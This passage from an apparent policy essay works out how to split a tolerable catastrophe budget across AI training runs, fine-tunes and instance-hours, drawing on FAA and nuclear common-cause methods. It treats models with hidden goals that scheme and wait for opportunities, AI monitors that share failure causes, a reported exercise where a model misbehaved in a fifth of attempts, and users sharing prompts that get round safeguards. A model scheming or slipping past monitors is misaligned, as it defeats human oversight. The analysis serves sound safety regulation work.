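| Fine-tune | Only on public platforms | No | Unclear, since most get little use | Often an individual |
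| Instance-hour | Yes, from operators' records | Only for one model doing similar work | For failures that arise in use | Whoever runs the instance |
| Single task | Yes, once someone defines a task | No | Only within one kind of task | User, operator and developer share it |
| Calendar year | Yes | No, because models and their numbers change | No | A government, at most |

As a unit, the single task resembles Pai's no-entry sign, but tasks vary much more than signs do. Summarising an email and managing a company's servers for a day would each count as one task. A failure rate per task also depends heavily on which cases people count, as Anthropic's search for break-ins showed, so it is useful only for a narrow class of tasks that regulators define in advance.

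A calendar year is a suitable unit for limiting total risk, but it provides no way to divide that limit among developers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating risk tolerance per unit of time, for example as at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The paper cites the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure as a precedent, but that limit applies per flight hour, so the total risk allowed each year grows with the fleet. The 10 percent limit would stay the same however many models there were.

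### Risk that arises once and risk that builds up with use

A bearing wears a little with every hour it runs. If a model acquires a hidden goal in training, running it for longer afterwards gives it more opportunities to act on that goal but doesn't change whether it has it.

A design flaw in an aircraft works in much the same way. The MCAS flaw was in every 737 MAX from the day the FAA certified the type, and it became dangerous when a sensor gave a false reading. Sensor faults occur as aircraft fly, so engineers can express the danger per flight hour. But that rate describes how often something triggers the flaw, which entered the fleet only once, with the design.

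Let *s* be the chance that a training run produces a model with a dangerous hidden goal. If it does, let *h* be the chance per instance-hour that the model causes a catastrophe. After *T* instance-hours:

chance of catastrophe = *s* × (1 − e^(−*hT*))

For small *T* this is close to *s* × *h* × *T*, which grows with use. For large *T* it levels off at *s*, because a model without a hidden goal never causes this kind of catastrophe however long it runs. With *s* at 1 in 100 and *h* at 1 in a million:

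| Instance-hours | Chance of catastrophe | Average chance per instance-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 0.63% | 1 in 160 million |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |

The average chance per hour falls a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, although the model and its training are the same. A developer could therefore meet an hourly target by planning to run the model for longer. The FAA closes a similar loophole by not letting engineers spread the risk of a landing over a ten-hour flight. A deployment of 10 million instances would also reach the bottom row's 100 million hours in only ten hours. The formula assumes a constant *h*, but a scheming model might wait for a good opportunity and have a perfect record until then.

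Hours are a poor measure even for ordinary errors, because a model that has stopped learning does not wear out. If it misreads an image today, it will misread the same image tomorrow. Pai calculates such a model's probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. Language models are less predictable, but for them too, a thousand hours of routine work may add less risk than one hour in an unfamiliar situation.

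A regulator would therefore need at least two targets. A limit per training run or fine-tune would cover goals that a model acquires in training, and a limit per instance-hour would cover failures that begin in use, such as an agent that misunderstands an instruction.

### A worked budget

Suppose a society will accept a 1 percent chance of at least one AI catastrophe in 20 years. This is about 1 in 2,000 per year, or 500 times a ceiling of 1 in a million per year, so anyone who prefers that ceiling should divide every target below by 500. Suppose also that developers carry out 1,000 frontier training runs and 1 million fine-tunes in that time, while 10 million instances run continuously. All of these counts are illustrative. The calculation takes four steps:

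1. Convert the 1 percent chance of at least one catastrophe into an expected number, assuming independent failures: −ln(1 − 0.01) = 0.01005.
2. Give runs, fine-tunes and instances a third each, or 0.00335.
3. Find the number of instance-hours: 10 million × 8,766 hours a year × 20 years = 1.75 trillion.
4. Divide each third by the number of units.

| Unit | Number over 20 years | Target per unit | Equivalent to about |
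|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier run | 1,000 | 3.4 in 1 million | 1 in 300,000 |
| Fine-tune | 1 million | 3.4 in 1 billion | 1 in 300 million |
| Instance-hour | 1.75 trillion | 1.9 in 1 quadrillion | 1 in 520 trillion |

The equal split is arbitrary, like the British assumption that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions. A regulator who thought most of the danger came from training could give runs 90 percent of the budget, which would relax the target for each run to about 1 in 110,000.

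Suppose the regulator skipped this calculation and borrowed aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour. Over 1.75 trillion instance-hours, that limit would allow about 1,750 catastrophes, or one every four days. If the regulator applied the same figure to each training run instead, the 1,000 runs together would have a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, which is more than 3,000 times stricter than their share of the budget requires. The nuclear benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per run would be too lenient, because it would allow a 9.5 percent chance of at least one catastrophe across the 1,000 runs. The strictness of a borrowed target therefore depends on how many units it covers.

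### What the actual counts do to the targets

Large training runs are the easiest to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025, from a list compiled by hand by the research group Epoch AI. Models can qualify for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or being widely cited, so some of the 95 are far smaller than the largest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts only models trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest run so far, and its median forecast is 14 to 16 of these a year from 2025 to 2028. Over 20 years, 15 a year would add up to 300 and 95 a year to 1,900, so the illustrative 1,000 lies between the two.

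Even these counts depend on what people mean by a run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This keeps many variants off the list, though Epoch concedes that some could matter in their own right. They might matter a great deal for scheming, because if hidden goals tend to form when developers train a model to complete long tasks, the later training could be more dangerous than the original run, and the count would not include it. The list also omits models that companies have never revealed, although a scheming model could do harm inside the company that built it.

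Fine-tunes are much harder to count. Hugging Face (2026), a platform where people publish models, reported more than 2 million public models in March. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that public model repositories grew from 2.43 million in January to 2.96 million in August. That is about 900,000 new repositories a year, or 18 million over 20 years if the rate stays the same.

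Many repositories contain quantized copies rather than new fine-tunes. These copies store an existing model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Counts for a single family vary too. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. A later Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448, with another 180 to 210 added each day. At that pace, Qwen alone would produce the illustrative million in about 14 years. Public counts also leave out fine-tunes that companies keep private.

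The supply of chips is the best available check on the number of instances. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If each chip ran one instance around the clock, there would be 17.1 million instances. But a large model may need eight chips or more, and one group of chips can serve many conversations at once, so the true figure could be several times lower or higher.

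The next table puts these counts into the same budget and assumes that each stays at its present level for 20 years.

| What is counted | Number over 20 years | Target per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs near the largest, 15 a year | 300 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Notable models, 95 a year | 1,900 | 1 in 570,000 |
| New public repositories, 900,000 a year | 18 million | 1 in 5.4 billion |
| Instance-hours, one instance per eight chips | 370 billion | 1 in 110 trillion |
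| Instance-hours, one instance per chip | 3 trillion | 1 in 900 trillion |
| Instance-hours, ten instances per chip | 30 trillion | 1 in 9 quadrillion |

The target for runs changes by a factor of six, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the risk itself. The target for fine-tunes is 18 times stricter than in the illustration. The target for instance-hours changes by a factor of 80 depending on what counts as an instance. Of these units, only training runs come close to satisfying premise 2.

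### Units of unequal danger

An equal share for each unit makes sense only if the units are about equally dangerous, and most published models are small. According to Hugging Face, the median downloaded open model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while a few large models raised the average to 20.8 billion. Fine-tunes of the same model may not be equally dangerous either. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of models on Hugging Face, finds that two fine-tunes of one parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. But the traits it tracks include licences, languages and documentation, which reveal little about a model's goals.

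Weighting models by popularity would not solve the problem, though it would let a regulator ignore most repositories. About 1.5 percent of them receive 99.2 percent of downloads, according to theCUBE Research. But one of the most popular models, with about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, only converts sentences into numbers so that software can compare them, and is far too simple to scheme. A capable fine-tune that one person downloads and gives access to a company's servers would get almost no weight.

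A regulator could give different runs different limits, as long as they add up to the same total. Suppose the 100 largest of the 1,000 runs received 90 percent of the third of the risk budget set aside for runs. Each could then have up to a 1 in 33,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, while each of the other 900 would have to stay below 1 in 2.7 million. The most dangerous runs would get the loosest limit. This may be the division that is easiest to comply with, because a small model that can't do much can meet a strict limit without effort. But it also rewards developers for building something dangerous, and a regulator might reasonably refuse to do that. The FAA avoids the issue by holding every large airliner to the same figure.

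### A fleet that keeps growing

The previous table assumed a constant number of models, but the number of frontier models depends heavily on the threshold regulators choose. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would have been trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 were 61 and 528. If a regulator set a risk limit for each such model in 2027 and didn't change it, the total permitted risk would grow about sevenfold in three years.

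A threshold that rises with the largest run gives a steadier count. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a nearly constant 14 to 16 models a year under such a threshold. But a run that counted as frontier in 2026 might fall below the threshold by 2028, and anyone could then train an equally capable model outside the budget. That would be acceptable only if defences had improved enough by then to make such a model less dangerous.

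The wider count of notable models may also grow. Epoch's median scenario has the annual number rising by 18 percent a year, although Stanford HAI counted fewer in 2025 than in 2024. If the number grew at that rate from 95 in 2025, the 20-year total would be about 14,000 instead of 1,900. A target that assumed 95 models every year would use up its 20-year allowance in a little over nine years.

To prevent this, a regulator could allot a twentieth of the budget to each year and divide it among that year's runs. The limit for each run would start at about 1 in 570,000 and tighten to 1 in 13 million by the last year. Developers would face the strictest limits when their models were most capable and probably hardest to assess, an arrangement aviation regulators have never attempted.

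Instances could multiply even faster. A chart in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from October 2026 shows the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppose the number of instances grew at that rate for five years from the illustrative 10 million, then stayed constant. Over 20 years they would run about 76 times as many hours as in the worked budget. If nobody tightened the hourly target, the chance of a catastrophe from instances would rise from about 0.3 percent to 23 percent. The number of instances may grow more slowly than computing power, since each instance of a larger model needs more chips.

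### One flaw, counted twice

Suppose each of 1,000 runs produces a model with 10,000 instances, and one of the models has a hidden goal. The rate of flawed runs is 1 in 1,000, and so is the rate of flawed instances (10,000 out of 10 million), because both count the same flaw. A regulator who added the two rates would double the estimated risk, and one who treated the 10,000 instances as separate potential accidents would exaggerate it much further.

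One remedy is to count every failure against the stage where its cause first appeared. A goal that emerged in the original training would count against that run, even if an instance acted on it years later, and one that emerged in fine-tuning would count against the fine-tune. The allowance for instance-hours would cover only failures with no earlier cause. Investigators would have to find out where a goal came from, which can be hard in practice because an unusual instruction may bring out a tendency left by training.

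Regulators could avoid that question by using a larger unit, the family, which consists of a training run and everything that descends from it. In the worked budget, each of the 1,000 families would have a single limit of about 1 in 100,000 on its chance of causing a catastrophe, covering the original model, its fine-tunes and all their instances. The developer could choose how to meet that limit. If a family's chance of containing a dangerous hidden goal were 1 in 1,000, safeguards would have to stop 99 in 100 of those goals from leading to catastrophe.

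Family trees already exist for many open models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses Hugging Face's records of which models people have fine-tuned, and about 1,500 mainline models underlie the open ecosystem. Epoch AI's 2025 list of 33 disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations likewise left out later versions built on the same base. Epoch AI noted that discussions of the EU's AI Act were also moving toward not treating a fine-tune separately unless it significantly changed the risk. That exception matters here because a fine-tune that introduces a new hidden goal would change the risk but might not change the model's score on any test.

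### Who would hold the budget

Developers can count their own runs, but none of them can see how much of the shared allowance the others have used. In the worked example, the developer of the 1,001st run could meet the per-run limit exactly and still push the total over 1 percent. Someone would have to keep a register of runs and be able to refuse new ones once the allowance was used up.

Campos and colleagues, like most others who have made proposals, would let regulators set the total risk budget. In the meantime, they want developers to state their own risk tolerances and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. But Stelling and colleagues found that one company's safety framework had no criteria for accepting risk from misalignment, so a regulator could not tell from it how much of a shared budget the company expected to use.

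How a regulator divides the budget would also affect developers' behavior. OpenAI released 19 of the 95 notable models in 2025. If every run received an equal share, OpenAI would get a fifth of that year's allowance, and any company could increase its share by training more models. If 20 developers received equal shares instead, OpenAI would get a twentieth, and each of its runs would face a limit four times as strict. A developer with a single run would get an allowance almost five times as large as under equal division by run. Companies might respond by setting up subsidiaries, each with its own allowance.

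A register of large runs seems feasible, since OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42 of the 95 models. But Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their most demanding models. A regulator would need the legal power to require those figures.

Fine-tunes pose a harder problem. Independent developers' share of downloads on Hugging Face rose from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, and software agents are beginning to retrieve models and launch computing jobs themselves. If every descendant counted against the original developer's allowance, one organisation would manage the allowance for each model family, but it would also be liable for strangers' work and have a strong reason not to publish its models. Aviation puts the duty on whoever makes the change. The FAA's guidance applies to companies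 that modify a certified aircraft as well as to its manufacturer. An inspector can find a modified aircraft in a hangar, but a regulator may never learn that someone has fine-tuned a downloaded model on a rented computer.

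## When failures are shared across the fleet

The worked budget treated 1,000 training runs as 1,000 separate chances of disaster. If every run has the same flaw, the runs are closer to a single chance. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly separate units or safeguards fail.

A shared cause of failure makes an accident more likely within one aircraft or power plant, because it can disable the backup along with the main system. If the failure rate per unit is fixed, a cause shared across the fleet makes accidents less frequent, but each one involves more units.

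### How aviation engineers look for shared causes

The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The rule is severe because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe. If a manufacturer cannot show that two hydraulic systems fail independently, it cannot justify the design by calculating that both rarely fail together.

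Manufacturers use three kinds of study to look for shared causes of failure. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers examine each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby, and for mistakes that installers or mechanics could make there. In a particular risk analysis, they start from an outside event, such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre, and trace everything it could damage at once. In a common mode analysis, they check the failures they combined in a fault tree for errors in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance that could cause them together.

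Common mode analysis is the most relevant to AI. Engineers can protect two computers from the same fire by installing them far apart, but distance doesn't help if both run the same faulty software. The FAA also warns about sensors that supply several systems, and about failures that are minor or major individually but hazardous or catastrophic when one cause produces them together.

All three studies cover one aircraft at a time. But a design flaw like the one in the 737 MAX is in every aircraft of that type, however well engineers have separated the systems inside each one.

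### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers usually estimate how likely shared causes are. In the simplest method, the beta-factor model, they divide a component's failure probability, *Q*, into an independent part and a part that it shares with every other component in its group. The shared fraction is β:

*Q* = (1 − β)*Q* + β*Q*

Suppose a plant has two safety channels, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when operators need it. If the channels are independent, the chance that both fail is:

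1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

If 5 percent of failures have a shared cause, both channels can fail through two independent faults or through the shared one:

(0.95/10,000)² + 0.05/10,000 ≈ 5 in 1 million

The joint failure is now 500 times more likely, and almost all of that probability comes from the shared cause. Further channels hardly help:

| Channels | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
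|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 200,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 200,000 |

To do better than 1 in 200,000, engineers have to make the channels less alike or each channel more reliable. The same correction would put the failure rate in the aviation example's fault tree over the limit. The main unit in that example failed once in 4 million flights. If 5 percent of those failures also disabled the standby unit, the aircraft would lose both units about 5 times in a billion flight hours from this cause alone, which is five times the limit.

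The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its risk analysts, describes the more detailed method the agency now uses. Analysts calculate what fraction of recorded failure events involved exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. For a group of four emergency diesel generators, about 98.7 percent of events involve one generator, 0.7 percent two, 0.5 percent three and 0.15 percent all four.

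These small fractions matter a lot. In one example, the NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* puts the chance that all four generators fail at about 1 in 22,000. The example implies that each generator has roughly a 3 percent chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all four generators would fail together less than once in a million attempts.

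Using different kinds of equipment does not always prevent shared failures. Nuclear plants have both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps to supply emergency water, so that one kind can work if the other fails. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing failed on pumps of both kinds. The NRC does not recommend explicitly modelling failures shared by different kinds of equipment, because there are so few cases that the estimates would be too uncertain to justify the effort.

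The agency is also cautious about tests passed after a failure. When one generator in the example has failed, analysts raise the probability that all four would have failed from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 590. They do not lower it again if the other three then pass a test. Shared failures are so rare that the others would usually pass even if the underlying problem, such as poor maintenance, could affect them too. Similarly, a developer that catches one instance misbehaving and finds the rest working normally can't rule out a shared problem, because the rest may not have met the same trigger.

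### Fukushima and the risk from a whole site

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Three of the six reactors had been running, and all three lost cooling and melted down. Hydrogen from the third reactor also leaked through shared ventilation pipes into the building of the fourth, which had no fuel in its core, and exploded there.

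The reactors shared an owner as well as a coastline. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026) write in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* that a chance to protect the plant was missed in 2008, when tsunami defences were put off. They blame a "safety myth", the belief that a plant that complies with the rules is safe. Such a belief is a common cause on a larger scale than a tsunami, because it can weaken every plant in a country.

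The core damage frequency of each reactor does not show whether accidents will affect one reactor at a time or several at once. The table assumes a site with three reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, and varies the share of core damage that comes from causes affecting the whole site.

| Share from site-wide causes | Accidents per 10,000 years | Damaged cores per 10,000 years | Chance per year that all three cores are damaged |
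|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 5% | 2.9 | 3 | 1 in 200,000 |
| All | 1 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 |

Every row meets the NRC's benchmark and has the same expected number of damaged cores, but a triple accident is 100 million times more likely in the bottom row than in the top one. Shared failures also make the accident record ambiguous. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were three accidents that damaged five reactors, so a failure rate based on them depends on whether an analyst counts accidents or reactors.

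Three damaged cores may also do more than three times the harm of one. In *Multi-Unit Risk Analysis*, a presentation for the Electric Power Research Institute, Wishart (2026) points out that reactors on one site may share electrical and emergency systems, and that several may need the same portable equipment. If three reactors need the same pump at once, it cannot save all three.

Regulators have only partly adapted. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations. It explains that safety goals traditionally apply to one reactor because analysts assessed one reactor at a time, and that Fukushima raised the question of goals for a whole site. Every numerical limit on core damage in the survey is still per reactor-year.

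Limits on deaths vary more. South Korea allows each reactor to add 5 in 10 million per year to a neighbour's risk of early death, so a site with six reactors could add 3 in a million. Britain calculates a neighbour's risk of death for the whole site, so a new reactor has to share the existing allowance. Its target for accidents that kill 100 people also covers the whole site. Neither country's limits would fall if someone built a similar plant at another site.

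More than 30 years have passed since the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last sponsored studies that followed accidents through to public harm, and those studies did not consider accidents at several reactors together. In August 2025 the NRC released a draft report on the combined risk from a whole site, covering two nearly identical reactors, their spent fuel pools and the dry storage of older fuel.

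To see how often reactors share failures, the NRC reviewed data on 341 common-cause failures at US plants from 1989 to 2021 and found ten incidents that affected similar components in two reactors. That is 3 percent of the total, or 8 percent if each reactor's database entries count separately. The agency's handbook gives the share as 10 percent. Six of the ten incidents involved strainers, which filter cooling water and can clog at both reactors when the same ice or marine life reaches them.

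For now, analysts multiply the usual common-cause fractions by 0.1 when components belong to different reactors. In the example with four generators, this lowers the chance that all fail from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 220,000. The estimates leave out an April 2003 incident in which extreme conditions disabled generators and strainers at two reactors. Analysts treat such hazards separately, so the factor of 0.1 is of little use for predicting another Fukushima.

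### Varying rates and shared uncertainty

A failure rate of 1 percent can describe a mixed fleet or an uncertain one. Suppose two factories make a part. Parts from one factory fail 2 percent of the time, and parts from the other never do. If a fleet of 100 has 50 parts from each, the chance of at least one failure is 64 percent. If all 100 parts came from the same factory, but nobody knows which, the chance is 43 percent:

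½ × (1 − 0.98^100) ≈ 43%

In both fleets, a randomly chosen part has a 1 percent chance of failing. The good and bad parts average out in the mixed fleet, but in the uncertain fleet one unknown fact applies to every part, so there is an even chance that no part can fail.

Usually an unknown rate could take many values, and statisticians often describe it with a beta distribution (which has nothing to do with the beta factor). The distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(0.1, 9.9) has a mean of 1 percent. It represents someone who thinks there are about two chances in three that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but also about one chance in 40 that it is above 1 in 10. The chance of no failure in *N* units is the product of *N* fractions:

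(9.9/10) × (10.9/11) × (11.9/12) × …

For 100 units, this gives a 78 percent chance of no failures and a 22 percent chance of at least one. The next table compares this result with those under other assumptions, keeping the expected number of failures at one.

| How the 100 units are related | Chance that a second unit fails, if one has | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
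| Independent, each at 1% | 1% | 63% | 1 in 13 million |
| Common rate, Beta(1, 99) | 2% | 50% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Common rate, Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 10% | 22% | 1 in 35 |
| Common rate, Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 50.5% | 5% | 1 in 43 |
| All fail together or none do | 100% | 1% | 1 in 100 |

Sharing therefore lowers the chance of at least one failure but makes a large number of failures far more likely. With 1,000 independent units, at least one failure is practically certain, but under Beta(0.1, 9.9) the chance is only 37 percent, rising to 50 percent with 10,000 units. Later units add less risk because each earlier success is evidence that the shared failure rate is low. After 100 units without a failure, the chance that the next one fails has fallen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,100.

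Premise 3 was that unit failures combine in a known way. The calculation suggests that this premise can be relaxed, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed *N* × *p*, however the units are related. If a society will tolerate a 1 percent chance of any failure in 100 units, a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each unit is always strict enough. When failures are shared, this limit is stricter than necessary, by a factor of 100 if all the units fail together or not at all.

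This guarantee holds only if *p* accounts for uncertainty about the failure rate. The median of Beta(0.1, 9.9) is about 1 in 16,000, because most of its weight is on very low rates. A developer that reported the median as its best guess would appear to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, and a regulator would calculate a total risk of 0.6 percent for 100 units. Given the developer's own uncertainty, the total risk would actually be 22 percent. A regulator should therefore ask for the mean, which fully accounts for the small chance of a high rate.

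The guarantee also covers only the chance of at least one failure, and a limit on each unit may do little to prevent many failures at once. If each of the 100 units just meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 and they share every cause of failure, the chance that all of them fail together is also 1 in 10,000. That may be far too high if people could contain one failure but not a hundred.

### How alike AI systems are

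All instances of a model share the same parameters, so a hidden goal that arose in training is in every instance or in none. But instances that share a tendency do not all act on it. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, for example, Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in only about a fifth of its attempts. Once a tendency exists, separate instances could fail almost independently if they meet unrelated situations.

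AI instances often don't fail independently. Users copy prompts that get round safeguards, and many instances may rely on the same software tool or read the same misleading web page. Any of these could affect many instances at once, much as one tsunami reached every reactor at Fukushima. A single exercise cannot measure how often failures would coincide in ordinary use.

Fine-tunes are less alike, because further training changes some or all of the parameters. Each one starts with any hidden goal its base model has, but later training could remove that goal, leave it unchanged or add a new one. The study of family resemblance among Hugging Face models did not track goals, so we can still only guess how often fine-tunes inherit one.

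The guess makes a large difference. Suppose each of 1,000 fine-tunes of one base model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous flaw.

| Source of the flaw | Chance that at least one fine-tune has it | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fine-tuning itself | 63% | Practically zero |
| Half the risk from each source | 39% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Always the base model | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

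Training runs have separate parameters but may share much else. Companies train on overlapping collections of public text, use similar techniques, and often use older models to help build new ones. Runs at the same company probably have more in common than runs at different companies. This overlap makes common-cause failures possible, but we can't infer from it how much of the risk they account for.

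Some arguments about scheming treat it as a property of the training method. According to METR's summary, Anthropic's claim that its next models are unlikely to have dangerous goals depends on the company keeping its current methods. If that is right, the company's next several models share most of their risk. Carlsmith's main argument also concerns training in general, but he thinks training could produce any of a wide range of goals, so two runs with the same method might turn out differently by chance.

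Researchers could test this by repeating a small run many times with different random starting values and counting how many of the models misbehave. If the count were always close to zero or the total, the method would matter more than chance. But frontier runs are too expensive to repeat a hundred times, and small models may not be capable of scheming.

Survey estimates do not separate the risk shared by all runs from the risk specific to each one. AI researchers who gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction or similar disempowerment were judging the future of AI as a whole. Some of their uncertainty must concern facts common to all runs, such as whether ordinary training tends to produce schemers, so dividing the 5 percent by the number of runs would not give the risk of a typical run.

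Shared flaws can also increase the chance of a catastrophe by defeating safeguards. Suppose a developer uses two AI monitors to watch a model, and each misses one dangerous action in ten. Independent monitors would both miss one in 100. If half of each monitor's misses had a shared cause, perhaps because both monitors came from the same base model, they would both miss about one in 19. A developer who had promised to stop 99 dangerous actions in 100 would then let through about five times as many as it claimed. The one-half share is only illustrative, since AI has no record of joint failures like the NRC's 341 events.

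### When dividing by the number of units works

Dividing a tolerable total of failures among instances is meaningless for hidden goals. Ten million copies of one model share a single probability of having the goal, and operators cannot reduce it by running each copy more carefully.

Dividing by instance-hours makes more sense for errors that begin in use, if the instances face unrelated situations. It is too lax when one event can affect many instances. Suppose ten million instances run for 20 years and each makes one serious error. If the errors were spread evenly, there would be about 57 an hour. If all ten million happened in the same hour, the failure rate per instance-hour would be the same, but nobody could respond to that many at once. A regulator who feared such an event would need a separate limit on how many instances can fail together, much as Britain has a separate target for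 nuclear accidents that kill 100 people.

Dividing the fleet-level failure target equally among fine-tunes is reasonable only for the risk that fine-tuning adds. The resulting limit is far too strict if it also covers flaws inherited from the base model. Even with inherited flaws excluded, the limit could be too lax if a popular training dataset has a hidden flaw. That flaw might spoil thousands of fine-tunes in the same month, even though each one's chance of failure stayed low.

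Training runs are the hardest case, because nobody knows how much of their risk is shared. The worked budget gave each of 1,000 runs a limit of about 1 in 300,000. If a single fact about training methods decided the outcome for all of them, each run could have a 1 in 300 chance of catastrophe without raising the fleet's total risk. The stricter limit is safe whether or not the risk is shared, but it could stop developers from training any models.

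A regulator could follow the beta-factor model and set separate limits for the risk from the shared training method and the risk each run adds. With a total of 1 percent over 100 runs, it might allow half for the method and divide the other half among the runs. The method could then have a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe, and each run could add 1 in 20,000. Developers would use the method's allowance only once, however many runs followed, but they would need a new one whenever they changed the method in a way that affected the risk. Someone would have to decide which changes affect the risk, and developers alter their methods with almost every model.

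Separate allowances would also not settle whether developers should use similar methods or different ones. If the first scheming model would be fatal, similar methods are better for a given average risk, because they lower the chance that at least one run goes wrong. If people could contain one scheming model with the help of sound ones, different methods are better, because the other models would be less likely to share its flaw.

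## Failures the numerical targets leave out

The calculations so far assume that parts fail at some average rate. Pumps and sensors do, but design mistakes and deliberate attacks don't follow such a rate, and regulators control them mainly by other means. A scheming model may have more in common with a design mistake or a saboteur than with a worn pump. If so, premise 4, that numerical targets can cover the feared failure, is in doubt.

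### What the FAA keeps out of the arithmetic

The FAA offers its probability figures only for judging "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. Its circular does not define the phrase, but it describes methods that suit failures whose frequency engineers can estimate from records and reduce with backups or inspections.

Even for these, a low probability may not be enough, because the ban on catastrophic single failures applies however unlikely the failure is. If one bolt holds a flight control together, the manufacturer has to design the control so that the aircraft survives a broken bolt, even if evidence shows that such bolts break only once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes an exception if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure would not happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for this exception.

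The rule applies only to outcomes that the manufacturer rates as catastrophic. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as less severe, partly because it expected pilots to counter it. The 737 MAX could therefore enter service with a version of MCAS that a single faulty sensor could trigger.

The FAA does not accept probabilities for crew errors. When a design depends on a pilot's action, the manufacturer must therefore consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and sometimes run simulator tests, to confirm that crews will notice a problem and can deal with it in time. If not, the manufacturer must change the task or the system.

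Some equipment is exempt from the probability limits for a similar reason. Emergency evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds, so the FAA asks for particular design features or reliability tests on some evacuation equipment. For certain brake failures, it limits the effect directly by requiring that no single failure more than double the aircraft's stopping distance. Engineers can include outside events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes in their calculations, but the FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage and other intentional acts.

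### Required work in place of a failure rate

The FAA does not count errors as failures, though an error may cause a failure. An error is a wrong action by a pilot or mechanic, or a mistake in a system's requirements, design or implementation.

Engineers traditionally found design errors by testing a system exhaustively. This still works for simple equipment, but a complex system has too many possible states to test them all. Manufacturers therefore use development assurance, a planned series of steps that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous the steps must be.

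For software, the FAA recognises DO-178C, the current version of a standard published by the industry body RTCA. The standard has five levels, and engineers choose the level according to the worst failure condition that a software error could help cause.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
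| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Each objective requires work that leaves evidence an inspector can review, such as tracing every piece of code to a requirement. Testing becomes more thorough at higher levels. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program applies the brakes if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled either of two levers. Level A tests would have to show that each of the three conditions, the wheels' contact with the ground and the position of each lever, can by itself change whether the program applies the brakes.

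None of the levels has a failure rate, because a program does not wear out or break at random as a part does. Meeting 71 objectives makes an error less likely, but nobody has established by how much, so under DO-178C engineers are not allowed to treat a level as a failure rate in their safety assessment. The earlier fault tree's total of 0.45 in a billion per flight hour did not include software errors.

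Software can also crash an aircraft while meeting all its requirements, if those requirements are wrong, as they were for MCAS. The FAA therefore expects developers to confirm both that the requirements are complete and correct and that the system meets them.

A regulator could draw up a similar list of required work for AI training runs, with more work for more capable models. But DO-178C is meant for code that people write to satisfy stated requirements. Training sets billions of numbers that nobody wrote for a stated purpose, so developers cannot trace them to requirements. A single prompt can run almost every line of a language model's code without revealing anything about the model's goals. AI developers would need different objectives, and they have no long service record to show which ones prevent hidden goals.

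### Sabotage and the defined threat

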